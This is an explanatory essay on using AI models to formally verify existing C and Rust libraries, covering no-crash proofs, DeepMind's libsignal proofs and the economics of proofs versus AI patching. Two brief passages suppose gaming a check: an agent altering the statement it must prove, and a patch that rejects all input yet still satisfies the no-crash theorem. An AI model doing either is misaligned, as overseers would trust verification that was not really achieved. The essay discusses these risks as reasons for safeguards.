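Claude can get stuck on a proof even when the program has no bug. It may have chosen an invariant that is true but too weak, or it may not have found the argument yet. A failing input shows that there is a bug, and anyone can confirm it by running the program on that input.

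The attempts exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the project. Some were logic errors, and one was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a common library for reading XML files.

Even an unfinished attempt at a proof can therefore be worthwhile. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads the development of Claude Code, had a Claude model formalize a software kit for building agents. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs, including race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus call this good news about finding bugs, but point out that it doesn't establish that the remaining code is correct.

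### 180 million lines of proof

Claude completed proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, and Rocq accepted about 180 million lines in total. The work took a few weeks, EconoTimes reports. seL4's developers produced about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year. At that rate, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years, although people would have written much shorter proofs.

Claude's proofs are extremely long for the amount of code they cover. The proof for a parser in cJSON, a small library for reading JSON data, has 630,000 lines, while the parser has 391 lines of C. That is about 1,600 lines of proof for each line of code, compared with 23 for seL4. Part of the difference is that the proof covers the compiled program, which also contains any library routines the parser calls. Proofs about machine code also need more detail, because machine code has no named variables or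 data types. Instead of "*i* ≤ *n*", Claude has to prove something like "this register holds the address of the buffer plus a number no greater than 16". OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction.

Rocq checks these lines, so nobody has to read them. But length is a poor basis for comparing the two projects, because seL4's theorem is much stronger. It requires the kernel to behave as its specification describes, while a program that satisfies the no-crash theorem could still always give wrong answers. The cost has fallen partly because of AI and partly because the no-crash project proved less.

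*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* gives a better idea of AI's share. It describes a proof about a compiler that took about 96 hours with AI instead of the usual months. If "months" means three to six months of full-time work, or roughly 500 to 1,000 hours, the proof went five to ten times faster with AI. This was one proof, and models have improved since the article appeared in April.

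### What the no-crash theorem leaves out

The 239 entry points are the ones for which Claude succeeded. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets that it could not prove. Anthropic used about 7,000 OSS-Fuzz entry points to test Mythos Preview's ability to cause crashes. The number of proved entry points is about 3% of that, and the remaining programs may be harder.

A proof for one entry point doesn't cover the whole library. Each harness calls particular functions with particular settings, and another program may call different functions or use different settings. In cJSON, Google's new harness exposed a flaw that an older harness for the same function had missed, and a proof about the older harness could have missed it too.

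The model also allows only one thread, so the program does one thing at a time. Many real programs use several threads, and the theorems do not rule out race conditions between them.

Each program is statically linked, meaning it contains its own copy of every library routine it uses. Most Linux programs instead load shared libraries when they start. If a user's machine has a different version of one of these libraries, the code that runs there isn't exactly the code the proof covers.

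The largest gap for most users is probably the processor. They run software compiled for x86 or Arm, while the proofs concern programs compiled for RISC-V. The compiler produces different instructions for each processor, and some libraries include hand-written code for each one. A proof about the RISC-V version is strong evidence, but not a guarantee, that the C code has no memory-safety errors on other machines. Even a RISC-V user has to assume that the processor behaves like the proof's model of it.

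Claude's patches need a separate check, because a patch that makes a function reject all input would still satisfy the no-crash theorem. Users won't run the version Claude proved until maintainers accept and release the patches. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, so others can check those proofs against code already in use.

### From no crashes to correct results

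Anthropic also tried to prove stronger statements. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib follows RFC 1950, the public standard for zlib's data format. The standard describes correct behaviour independently of the code, and few old programs have a description as precise.

In a second experiment, Claude wrote a new interpreter in Rust that runs code written in a subset of Python. Claude used Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs, to prove that the interpreter matches a formal description of how CPython, the standard Python interpreter, behaves.

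The specification could have been wrong, so the researchers also ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 mismatches were all due to known edge cases.

Anthropic then planted seven bugs in the interpreter to compare the proof with random testing. Random tests missed five of them, while the proof caught all seven because the modified interpreter no longer satisfied its specification.

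A proof has to catch any bug that violates its specification, so the experiment mainly shows that the specification was detailed enough to cover all seven. IronFleet's specification failed a similar test. Seven bugs are also a small sample. A proof that could catch only 65% of such bugs would still have about a 5% chance of catching all seven. But the difference between missing none and missing five is large, and an interpreter can clearly still have bugs after more than a million matching test results.

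### Theorem's price estimates

Theorem estimates that verifying OpenSSL would cost about $220,000. If OpenSSL has about half a million lines of C, this is 44 cents per line, roughly a thousandth of seL4's cost per line. The actual cost could be higher, because OpenSSL may contain code that is much harder to prove than the libraries completed so far. Still, $220,000 is close to the yearly cost of one security engineer, and large companies that depend on OpenSSL could easily pay it.

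The errors a proof rules out depend on its theorem. A proof that OpenSSL has no memory-safety errors would have ruled out Heartbleed, which let attackers read past the end of a buffer into a server's private memory, as long as the theorem covered the faulty function. It would not rule out a mistake that made OpenSSL accept a false certificate, since the program can do that without a memory-safety error.

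Theorem's other estimate is for Nix, a package manager that offers more than 100,000 pieces of software. The company expects $134 million to be enough to cover 95% of the machine code in the collection by the end of 2027, assuming AI capability keeps doubling every two months.

The project was published in October 2026, about 14 months before the end of 2027. That is enough time for seven doublings, or a 128-fold improvement. The table shows how much the cost of a proof depends on the pace of doubling. It assumes that the cost falls in proportion to the improvement and that all the work takes place at the end of 2027.

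| Time for capability to double | Improvement by the end of 2027 | Cost of covering 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 128-fold | $134 million |
| 3 months | 25-fold | $680 million |
| 4 months | 11-fold | $1.5 billion |
| 6 months | 5-fold | $3.4 billion |
| No further improvement | none | $17 billion |

If capability doubled every four months, still a very fast rate, the cost would be 11 times Theorem's estimate. A more capable model may also solve harder problems without solving easy ones more cheaply, in which case the table's assumption about cost is wrong. The OpenSSL estimate is therefore more useful for decisions today, and the Nix estimate is best read as a projection of recent progress continuing unchanged.

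Covering 95% of the machine code would remove less than 95% of the risk. The last 5% might include the programs that are hardest to prove, such as those with many threads, and attackers would have good reason to concentrate on them.

### How Google DeepMind verified Signal

The no-crash proofs establish one modest property for many libraries. A system of AI agents from Google DeepMind proved several detailed properties of a single library, libsignal, which contains the official implementation of Signal's encryption protocol. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the system.

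People and an agent first wrote the specification together in Lean, and people had to approve the result. Writing a specification is hard for a security protocol, because a statement such as "nobody else can read the messages" has to become precise about who might try to read them and what they already know.

The researchers also needed a formal description of AArch64, the 64-bit Arm instruction set that nearly all phones use. The description defines how each instruction changes the processor's registers and memory, so a theorem can refer to the compiled program itself, as Anthropic's theorems do.

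A team of other agents then searched for proofs without human help. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification. Otherwise, an agent could have made its task easier by changing the statement it was supposed to prove.

The proofs cover two parts of Signal's protocol. PQXDH is the handshake in which two people's devices agree on their first secret key, using a method that should withstand quantum computers. The Triple Ratchet keeps replacing the keys as the conversation continues. The agents proved four properties of the compiled code:

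- Handshake secrecy: nobody else learns the key that the two devices agree on.
- Authentication: each device is really communicating with the one it expects.
- Forward secrecy: someone who steals the current keys can't use them to read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: after a theft, fresh keys eventually shut the thief out again.

The agents wrote two kinds of security proof. Symbolic proofs assume that encryption is perfect, so an attacker can open a message only with the right key. They cover every way the attacker could intercept, replay or combine messages. Computational proofs are more realistic because they treat keys and messages as strings of bits that an attacker may try to guess. They show that anyone with a good chance of breaking the protocol could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard to solve.

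People had proved such properties of Signal's protocol before, but only on paper or in a model. Even if a protocol is secure, a programmer can make its code insecure, for instance by using an old key instead of a new one. Chaudhuri and colleagues say theirs are the first proofs to connect a protocol's security to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

They count about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. (Kohli and Chaudhuri said "over three million" in their announcement.) The proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that nobody has proved. People need to examine only those lines, about one for every 250 lines of proof, but at 100 lines an hour this would still take a reviewer 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks. The reviewer would also have to understand both cryptography and Arm processors.

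Lean's kernel is also part of the trusted base. Lean (2026) lists several independently written kernels, in Rust, C++ and Lean itself, and invites anyone to build another. Checking a proof with two or three of them would make an error like the one that became known in August much less dangerous.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also used the method to find historical bugs. These test a specification more realistically than invented bugs because programmers actually made them. But the people who write a specification may already know about famous old bugs, so catching those is weaker evidence that the specification would catch undiscovered ones.

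According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs cover a small program built to use the libsignal library for one-to-one sessions and messages. They give no guarantee for other parts of the library or for the Signal app as a whole. They also cannot protect a user whose phone already contains spyware, which can read messages from the screen.

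| Project | Software | What the proof establishes | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | The kernel behaves as specified | 200,000 |
| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 programs compiled for RISC-V | No crash on any input under 64 MB | 180 million |
| AlphaProof Code | A program compiled for Arm that uses libsignal | Four security properties of one-to-one messaging | 6.5 million |

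### What happens when the code changes

A proof covers one version of a program. If a developer changes a line, the theorem still holds for the old version but may not hold for the new one. Proofs about compiled code are especially sensitive to change because a newer compiler may choose different instructions or move data to different addresses, even when the source code stays the same.

seL4's developers found that the cost of updating a proof depended much more on the kind of change than on its size. They added a system call that combined several existing ones in a day, and needed less than a week to adjust the proof. Another change introduced single-use permissions to reply to a message. It affected less than 5% of the code, but the developers needed about a person-year to re-verify the kernel, because many of their invariants were no longer true.

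The same thing can happen in a small program. Suppose other functions rely on a proved statement that `store_name` never stores more than 16 bytes. If a developer rewrites the copying loop to make it faster, only the proof about that loop has to change. If the developer instead allows names of 32 bytes, they have to recheck every proof that relied on the limit of 16, and some of the other functions may now overflow.

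Adapting an old proof to new code is called proof repair. *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) includes it among the topics that designers of formally verifiable languages should consider. Proof repair suits language models well because the model can start from the old proof, the code change and the checker's error messages, and the checker will reject a bad repair. The statement of the no-crash theorem also stays the same from one version to the next. A specification of what a program should do needs more human attention, because a new feature may change what counts as correct.

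The cost of updating a proof when the software changes will matter at least as much as the cost of the first proof. If each update to a proof of OpenSSL cost a tenth of Theorem's estimate for the first proof, and the project made four releases a year, upkeep would cost $88,000 a year. If every release needed a new proof, it would cost $880,000. Nobody has published figures from maintaining a large AI-written proof over several years, so it isn't clear which estimate is closer.

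Rechecking the proofs also takes computing time, but a large project can manage this. Volunteers and companies have written thousands of proofs about Rust's standard library, which keeps changing. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes how faster compilation made it practical to run all the proofs in continuous integration, the automatic checks that follow each proposed change. If a change breaks a proof, the developer finds out before the change reaches users. These checks can also expose skipped proofs like those in libcrux.

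A broken proof shouldn't always delay a release. If attackers are already using a flaw, maintainers should publish a tested patch at once and repair the proof afterwards. For ordinary changes, they can repair the proof before releasing, and a proof that can't be repaired may be the first sign of a new bug.

Maintainers would also come to depend on AI models to update the proof. No volunteer will repair a 630,000-line proof by hand, so if a project lost access to a capable model, its proof would soon cover only an outdated version of the program. The program would still work, though, and the project would be no worse off than before it had the proof.

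### Does it still make sense to rewrite old code?

Until recently, anyone who wanted a verified version of an old library usually had to write a new one and persuade people to switch. Verifying the existing code avoids this problem because people already use it.

Zlib has both a verified rewrite, lean-zip, and a proof about the version in the Linux kernel. The rewrite helps only people who adopt it, while the proof is about code that Linux users already have, although their machines may run it on a different processor from the one in the proof.

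Proofs about compiled code also help with programs written in old languages. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* explains that a proof about source code requires a formal semantics, which is a precise mathematical account of what each expression in the language means, and that languages such as COBOL may not have one. A proof about the compiled program doesn't need a semantics for the source language, but someone would first have to describe the processors in the IBM mainframes that often run COBOL programs.

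Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, presented a project called Signal Shot that would translate Signal's Rust code into Lean with a tool named Aeneas and prove the translation correct. Signal's users would keep running the Rust version. A proof about source code is easier to understand than one about machine instructions, and the developers can relate each step to their own code. But the guarantee depends on Aeneas and the Rust compiler, while the proofs from AlphaProof Code depend on neither.

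Translating a program can cost less per line than proving the existing code. Intel translated a Git program from C into Rust for about three cents per line, and the translation of Bun cost 31 cents per line, while Theorem's estimate for OpenSSL implies 44 cents per line for a proof. However, the translation prices leave out most of the work of making sure that the new program behaves like the old one, which took months when Anthropic moved its Messages API to Rust. Proving the existing code avoids that work if the code doesn't have to change. Each bug that Claude patches along the way adds some of it back, but far less than a new program would.

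Rewriting in Rust still has advantages for code that developers change often. Rust's compiler checks each new version for memory-safety errors in minutes, at almost no cost and for any processor that Rust supports. When developers change a verified C program, they have to repair its proof, possibly once for each processor. Old code can also be so tangled that its maintainers are afraid to change it, and proving that it doesn't crash won't make it easier to read.

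Kleppmann expects AI to make verification cheaper. He also expects it to make verification more necessary, because he would rather have a proof that AI-generated code is correct than have people review it. If he is right, more proofs will be about new programs. But proving existing code correct in place is most attractive for a stable C library that millions of programs use and nobody has a good reason to replace.

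A project can use both a memory-safe language and a formal proof. Signal's developers had already written libsignal in Rust, which made most memory-safety errors unlikely. Rust's compiler can't check whether stealing the current keys would reveal earlier messages, but AlphaProof Code proved for the existing program that it would not.

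## Does cheap patching make proofs less urgent, or only buy time?

Patches and proofs are both getting cheaper, so the owner of an old C library has to decide how much to spend on each, and whether to buy a proof now or wait for the price to fall further. The choice depends partly on whether defenders can ever find all the bugs.

### Can defenders find nearly every bug?

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* gives the most optimistic answer, that the "defects are finite" and defenders can finally find them all. Mozilla never used to expect to remove every exploitable flaw from Firefox, and tried instead to make attacks too expensive for all but the richest attackers. Those attackers had an advantage because people could find bugs that fuzzers missed, and an attacker could spend months looking for one such bug while Mozilla had to protect the whole browser. Mozilla now considers Mythos Preview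 as capable as the best human researchers, and expects this advantage to fade as such bugs become cheap for everyone to find.

This argument only works if there is a limit to how subtle bugs can be. Otherwise, each stronger model will find flaws that the last one missed. Mozilla expects a limit because people designed Firefox in modules that they could understand, and because Mythos Preview had found no bug that an excellent researcher couldn't have found. Even with a limit, finding all the bugs could take many more models, since Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities that remained after the search with Opus 4.6. Mozilla also warns in a footnote that AI-written code may become too complicated for people to understand. If that happens, the difficulty of finding bugs could grow as fast as the models improve.

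Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same course as fuzzers. When large-scale fuzzing began, people worried that it would help attackers find vulnerabilities faster. It did, but fuzzers then became a standard tool for defenders. They expect the same of language models because defenders will be able to fix bugs before releasing new code, but they warn that attackers may benefit first. Opus 4.6 built only two working exploits from a set of Firefox bugs, while Mythos Preview, given the same bugs, produced working exploits 181 times.

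Fuzzing made many programs safer but left tens of thousands of flaws for language models to find. Its record is good evidence that defenders will benefit from automated bug-finding, but weaker evidence that they will find nearly every flaw.

Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) agrees that the technology favours defenders, but only if they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Firefox can do this because it has paid staff and automatic updates. Many open-source projects can't. By November 2026, maintainers had released fixes for only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

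### Can anything short of a proof end the contest?

Galois, a company that develops verification tools, draws the opposite conclusion from Firefox, where Mozilla's 423 security fixes in April outnumbered those of the previous 15 months combined. Galois thinks this should terrify people, because attackers can search in the same way and need only one good bug, while defenders have to find them all. Defenders also can't tell when they have found them all. Leip wants stronger evidence that software is secure than "our method failed to find a bug".

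Anthropic wrote in October that the standard defences were no longer sufficient and that people needed ways to prove code free of bugs. Nicholas Carlini is an author of both that article and the April report, which predicted that defenders would come out ahead. The two views are compatible, because defenders may gain more from language models than attackers do and still lose to an attacker who finds a single bug they missed.

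Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026), in *Escaping the Quicksand*, add that the supply of bugs will grow. AI makes programming cheaper, so people will write much more code, using the same cycle of testing and fixing that produced today's flaws. They think AI bug-finding will speed up a "Red Queen's race", in which each side must keep improving just to keep up with the other. This would be a problem even if Mozilla could remove every bug from today's Firefox. Carlini and colleagues would reply that a model can search new code before release. The disagreement is therefore about how many bugs that search would leave for an attacker with next year's model, which nobody has measured yet.

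The new proofs still leave important gaps, so Galois promises too much when it calls a proof "the last patch you need". Leip's theorem about an x86 program allows the program to crash during startup. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents verified xv6, a small operating-system kernel written for teaching. The agents proved that the kernel doesn't crash and that a few programs run correctly on it. They didn't prove that one program can't read another's data, although such memory isolation is one of the first things Galois wants proofs to guarantee.

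A stronger theorem could close each of these gaps. Unlike patching, even a narrow proof rules out every bug of the kind it covers, including those that no current model can find.

### How each method improves the other

Donaldson worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years, then moved to fuzzing because it found real bugs in programs with millions of lines of code, which he had no hope of verifying. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), he writes that AI may make it possible to verify programs of that size, but that testing specifications, including by fuzzing, is more important than ever.

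Trying to prove a program correct is also a good way to find bugs. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 copy the standard Python interpreter into Lean, one function at a time. An agent compared each copy with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent reviewed the result. By November, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of the code. The work produced 418 bug reports. Most were minor, but about 55 described ways ordinary Python code could crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

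The xv6 proof exposed 11 bugs in the kernel and another in the processor model it relied on. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that proofs about the Monad blockchain exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. Proof attempts may be most useful for logic bugs, which sanitizers can't confirm.

Fuzzing can also test the assumptions behind a proof. *Keel* (2026) presents a verified program that runs inside the Linux kernel and checks proofs about code that users want to load there. The researchers fuzzed it alongside an unverified checker, using about 64 million altered proofs. The verified checker never crashed, hung or leaked memory. Fuzzing exposed five listed bugs in the unverified checker, two of which the researchers found only by fuzzing. The tests checked that the compiled verified program behaved as its proof assumed, though they couldn't strengthen the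 proof itself.

Fuzzing harnesses can also serve as specifications, as they did in Anthropic's work with Theorem, but a harness written for fuzzing may be too narrow. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a library that reads a stream of data in pieces. Its read function should limit each request to the data that remain, but it mistakenly uses the total size of the stream as the limit. The harness opens a stream, reads from it once and closes it. A single read from the beginning can't pass the end, so a proof that the harness never crashes succeeds. But a program that asks for 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream will read 16 bytes too far.

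Lim and colleagues propose "verification harnesses", which turn the input into any sequence of calls that the library's rules allow. They exclude sequences such as reading from a stream before opening it, because a crash would then be the caller's fault. An attempt to prove the example library safe would now fail at the second read and expose the bug. Lim and colleagues have published such harnesses for 29 libraries. These harnesses are harder to prove than ordinary ones because the proof has to cover sequences of any length.

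Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod recommend a similar approach for specifications. A developer can write one as an ordinary program that checks whether a recorded behaviour is allowed, use it as a test oracle straight away, and attempt a proof later if the software is important enough. Tolmach and Klaus likewise say that a formal model can be worth building before a proof is complete, because engineers can fuzz the real program against it.

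### Does cheap patching weaken the demand for proofs?

Patching could also discourage the use of proofs. Kleppmann explains that for most software, the expected cost of bugs has been lower than the cost of the proofs that would prevent them. If patching makes bugs less costly, proofs become even harder to justify, and owners may keep poor code they would otherwise have replaced.

Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod describe incentives that would make this worse. Companies want to release products quickly, so they build on existing systems, while users and society bear most of the risk. Companies that could pay to reduce that risk often choose not to. Mozilla says it can't afford to stop everything and rewrite decades of C++. However, the cost of rewriting kept such code in use long before patching became cheap, so Firefox's old code is poor evidence that cheap patching keeps old code in use.

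Interest in proofs has grown along with AI bug-finding. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) reports a large rise in Google searches for formal verification over the past two years. He attributes this mainly to AI coding, since people don't fully understand the programs agents write and want another way to check them. Keles reports that the number of verification startups is growing rapidly, and says greater security risks have made verification more valuable. Donaldson's project has a grant from the UK's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which is paying teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs.

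This is fairly good evidence against a general loss of interest. But searches, startups and grants don't show whether the owners of old libraries are adopting proofs. Proofs have also become much cheaper, so demand could be rising even if patching is slowing its growth. A better test would be to follow similar libraries and see whether those that receive many AI-written patches adopt proofs less often.

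### When is it worth waiting for a cheaper proof?

Suppose a proof costs *C* today and its price halves every *h* months. An owner who waits *h* months saves *C*/2, but bears any loss during that time that the proof would have prevented. Waiting pays only if

expected loss over *h* months < *C*/2

Theorem's estimate for OpenSSL gives *C* = $220,000. If *h* is two months, waiting that long saves $110,000. The owner should buy the proof now if it would prevent an expected loss of more than $110,000 over those two months, and otherwise wait. An owner who waits faces the same choice two months later, with the proof at half the price.

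The expected loss from an attack is the damage multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of losing $12 million is an expected loss of $120,000. If the expected loss over two months without patching is $120,000, the owner should buy the proof at once. The table shows what happens if patching removes part of that loss.

| Share of the loss that patching removes | Remaining loss per two months | Sensible wait | Price of the proof by then |
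|---|---|---|---|
| None | $120,000 | None | $220,000 |
| 50% | $60,000 | 2 months | $110,000 |
| 90% | $12,000 | 8 months | $13,750 |
| 99% | $1,200 | 14 months | about $1,700 |

In this model, patching makes the proof less urgent. Each time patching halves the remaining loss, it makes sense to wait about two months longer for the proof. In the 90% case, an owner who waits eight months loses $48,000 and then pays $13,750 for the proof. The total of $61,750 is much less than the $220,000 that a proof costs today.

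Fixing 90% of the flaws may not remove 90% of the loss, though. If an attacker secretly knows of ten flaws, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will remain unfixed. If the loss fell only to 65% of $120,000, or $78,000, the owner should wait two months instead of eight. A backlog of unreleased fixes would shorten the wait further.

### What if the price stops falling?

Some of the cost of a proof may never fall much. Tolmach and Klaus say that as proofs become cheaper to write, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and modelling the program correctly. People still have to review that work. Suppose AI writes the proof for free, but the review costs $20,000 and upkeep costs $12,000 a year. Over ten years that comes to $140,000, or $14,000 a year.

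In the table's last row, the remaining loss is $7,200 a year, which is less than a proof would cost, so the owner should keep patching and never buy one. If patching removes 90% of the loss, the remaining $72,000 a year is well above $14,000, so the owner should still buy the proof after about eight months. Patching can therefore replace a proof only if the remaining loss stays below the lowest price that proofs will ever reach, including upkeep.

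Maintaining proofs is the hardest of these burdens to predict. In a 1979 critique that Donaldson quotes, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis saw no reason to believe that verifying a changed program would be easier than verifying the original. Donaldson thinks this objection will be much weaker if AI can repair proofs automatically. But he also describes recent trouble at Amazon Web Services, where small, seemingly unrelated edits could stop automatic tools from verifying code they had previously verified. In one large project, this happened often enough to delay releases.

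Only the $220,000 is a published estimate. The losses, the effects of patching and the fixed costs are invented to show how the model works. The two-month halving time comes from Theorem's assumption about AI capability, and nobody has shown that prices will fall as quickly. A better AI model may cost more to run, and a company that sells proofs may keep some of the savings as profit.

If prices halved every six months instead of every two, the owner would have to wait six months to save the same $110,000. The proof would then be worth buying now if it prevented a loss of more than about $18,300 a month, down from $55,000. The owner therefore has more reason to buy now when prices fall more slowly, provided the proof is worth its price at all.

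The result also depends on whose losses count. Kleppmann points out that users, not developers, usually bear the cost of bugs. If 10,000 companies each expect to lose $12 over two months, none of them has a reason to pay $220,000 for a proof. Their combined loss is $120,000, so buying one together would be worthwhile if it prevented losses at that rate for at least four months.

The model leaves out the bugs that a proof attempt would expose, and finding them sooner is a reason to start earlier. An owner who waits can still prepare by writing a verification harness or a specification that works as a test oracle. Both improve testing now and will be ready when the price of a proof has fallen.

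### A parser, a cryptographic library and a browser

At Theorem's price of about 44 cents per line, proving a 5,000-line parser would cost about $2,200. Waiting two months would save $1,100. But if the parser's flaws cost its users a combined $10,000 a year, they would lose about $1,670 in those two months, so they should have it proved now.

If patching removed 90% of that loss, they should wait six months, when the proof would cost only $275. That is less than three hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, so the cost of reviewing the harness would matter more than the proof's price. Obscure parsers can wait, but a widely used one is probably the best place to start with proofs, because parsers tend to change slowly and often read data from untrusted sources.

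A mistake in a cryptographic library can expose the data of millions of people, and patching probably removes less of the risk here because sanitizers can't detect most errors in cryptographic logic. Suppose flaws would cost users a total of $3 million a year and patching removes 70% of this. The remaining loss is $150,000 over two months, which is enough to justify paying $220,000 for a proof now. A company that bears a fiftieth of that loss should wait a year if it has to pay for the proof alone, so this is a good case for joint funding.

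The $220,000 may not pay for a proof that the library gives correct answers, and in cryptography correctness matters more than the absence of crashes. If such a proof cost five times as much and prevented the same loss, the users should wait four months. Public standards define the correct answers for many cryptographic functions, so at least part of the specification already exists.

At the same price per line, a proof for a browser with 25 million lines would cost $11 million, and waiting two months would save $5.5 million. But price per line is a poor guide to the total cost for software this large. Donaldson cites a study of large proofs which suggests that a proof's length grows with the square of the length of the statement being proved. A statement ten times as long might therefore need a proof 100 times as long.

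If the browser had a new version every four weeks and each one required a tenth of the original proof work, keeping the proof up to date would cost about $14 million a year at today's prices, more than the original proof.

Nobody could write a complete specification for some parts of the browser. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define precisely what an engine should do, but whether a seat is right depends partly on taste and on what people want. A proof could still show that a menu never crashes the browser, but it couldn't show that the menu is good.

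Browser makers should therefore keep patching the whole program and use proofs for selected parts. Parsers and cryptographic routines are good candidates, for the reasons above. The sandbox is another, because Mozilla says attackers try to combine a bug there with one in the code that displays pages. If a proof covered every way out of the sandbox, an attacker who exploited a display-code bug that Mozilla hadn't yet found still couldn't get out.
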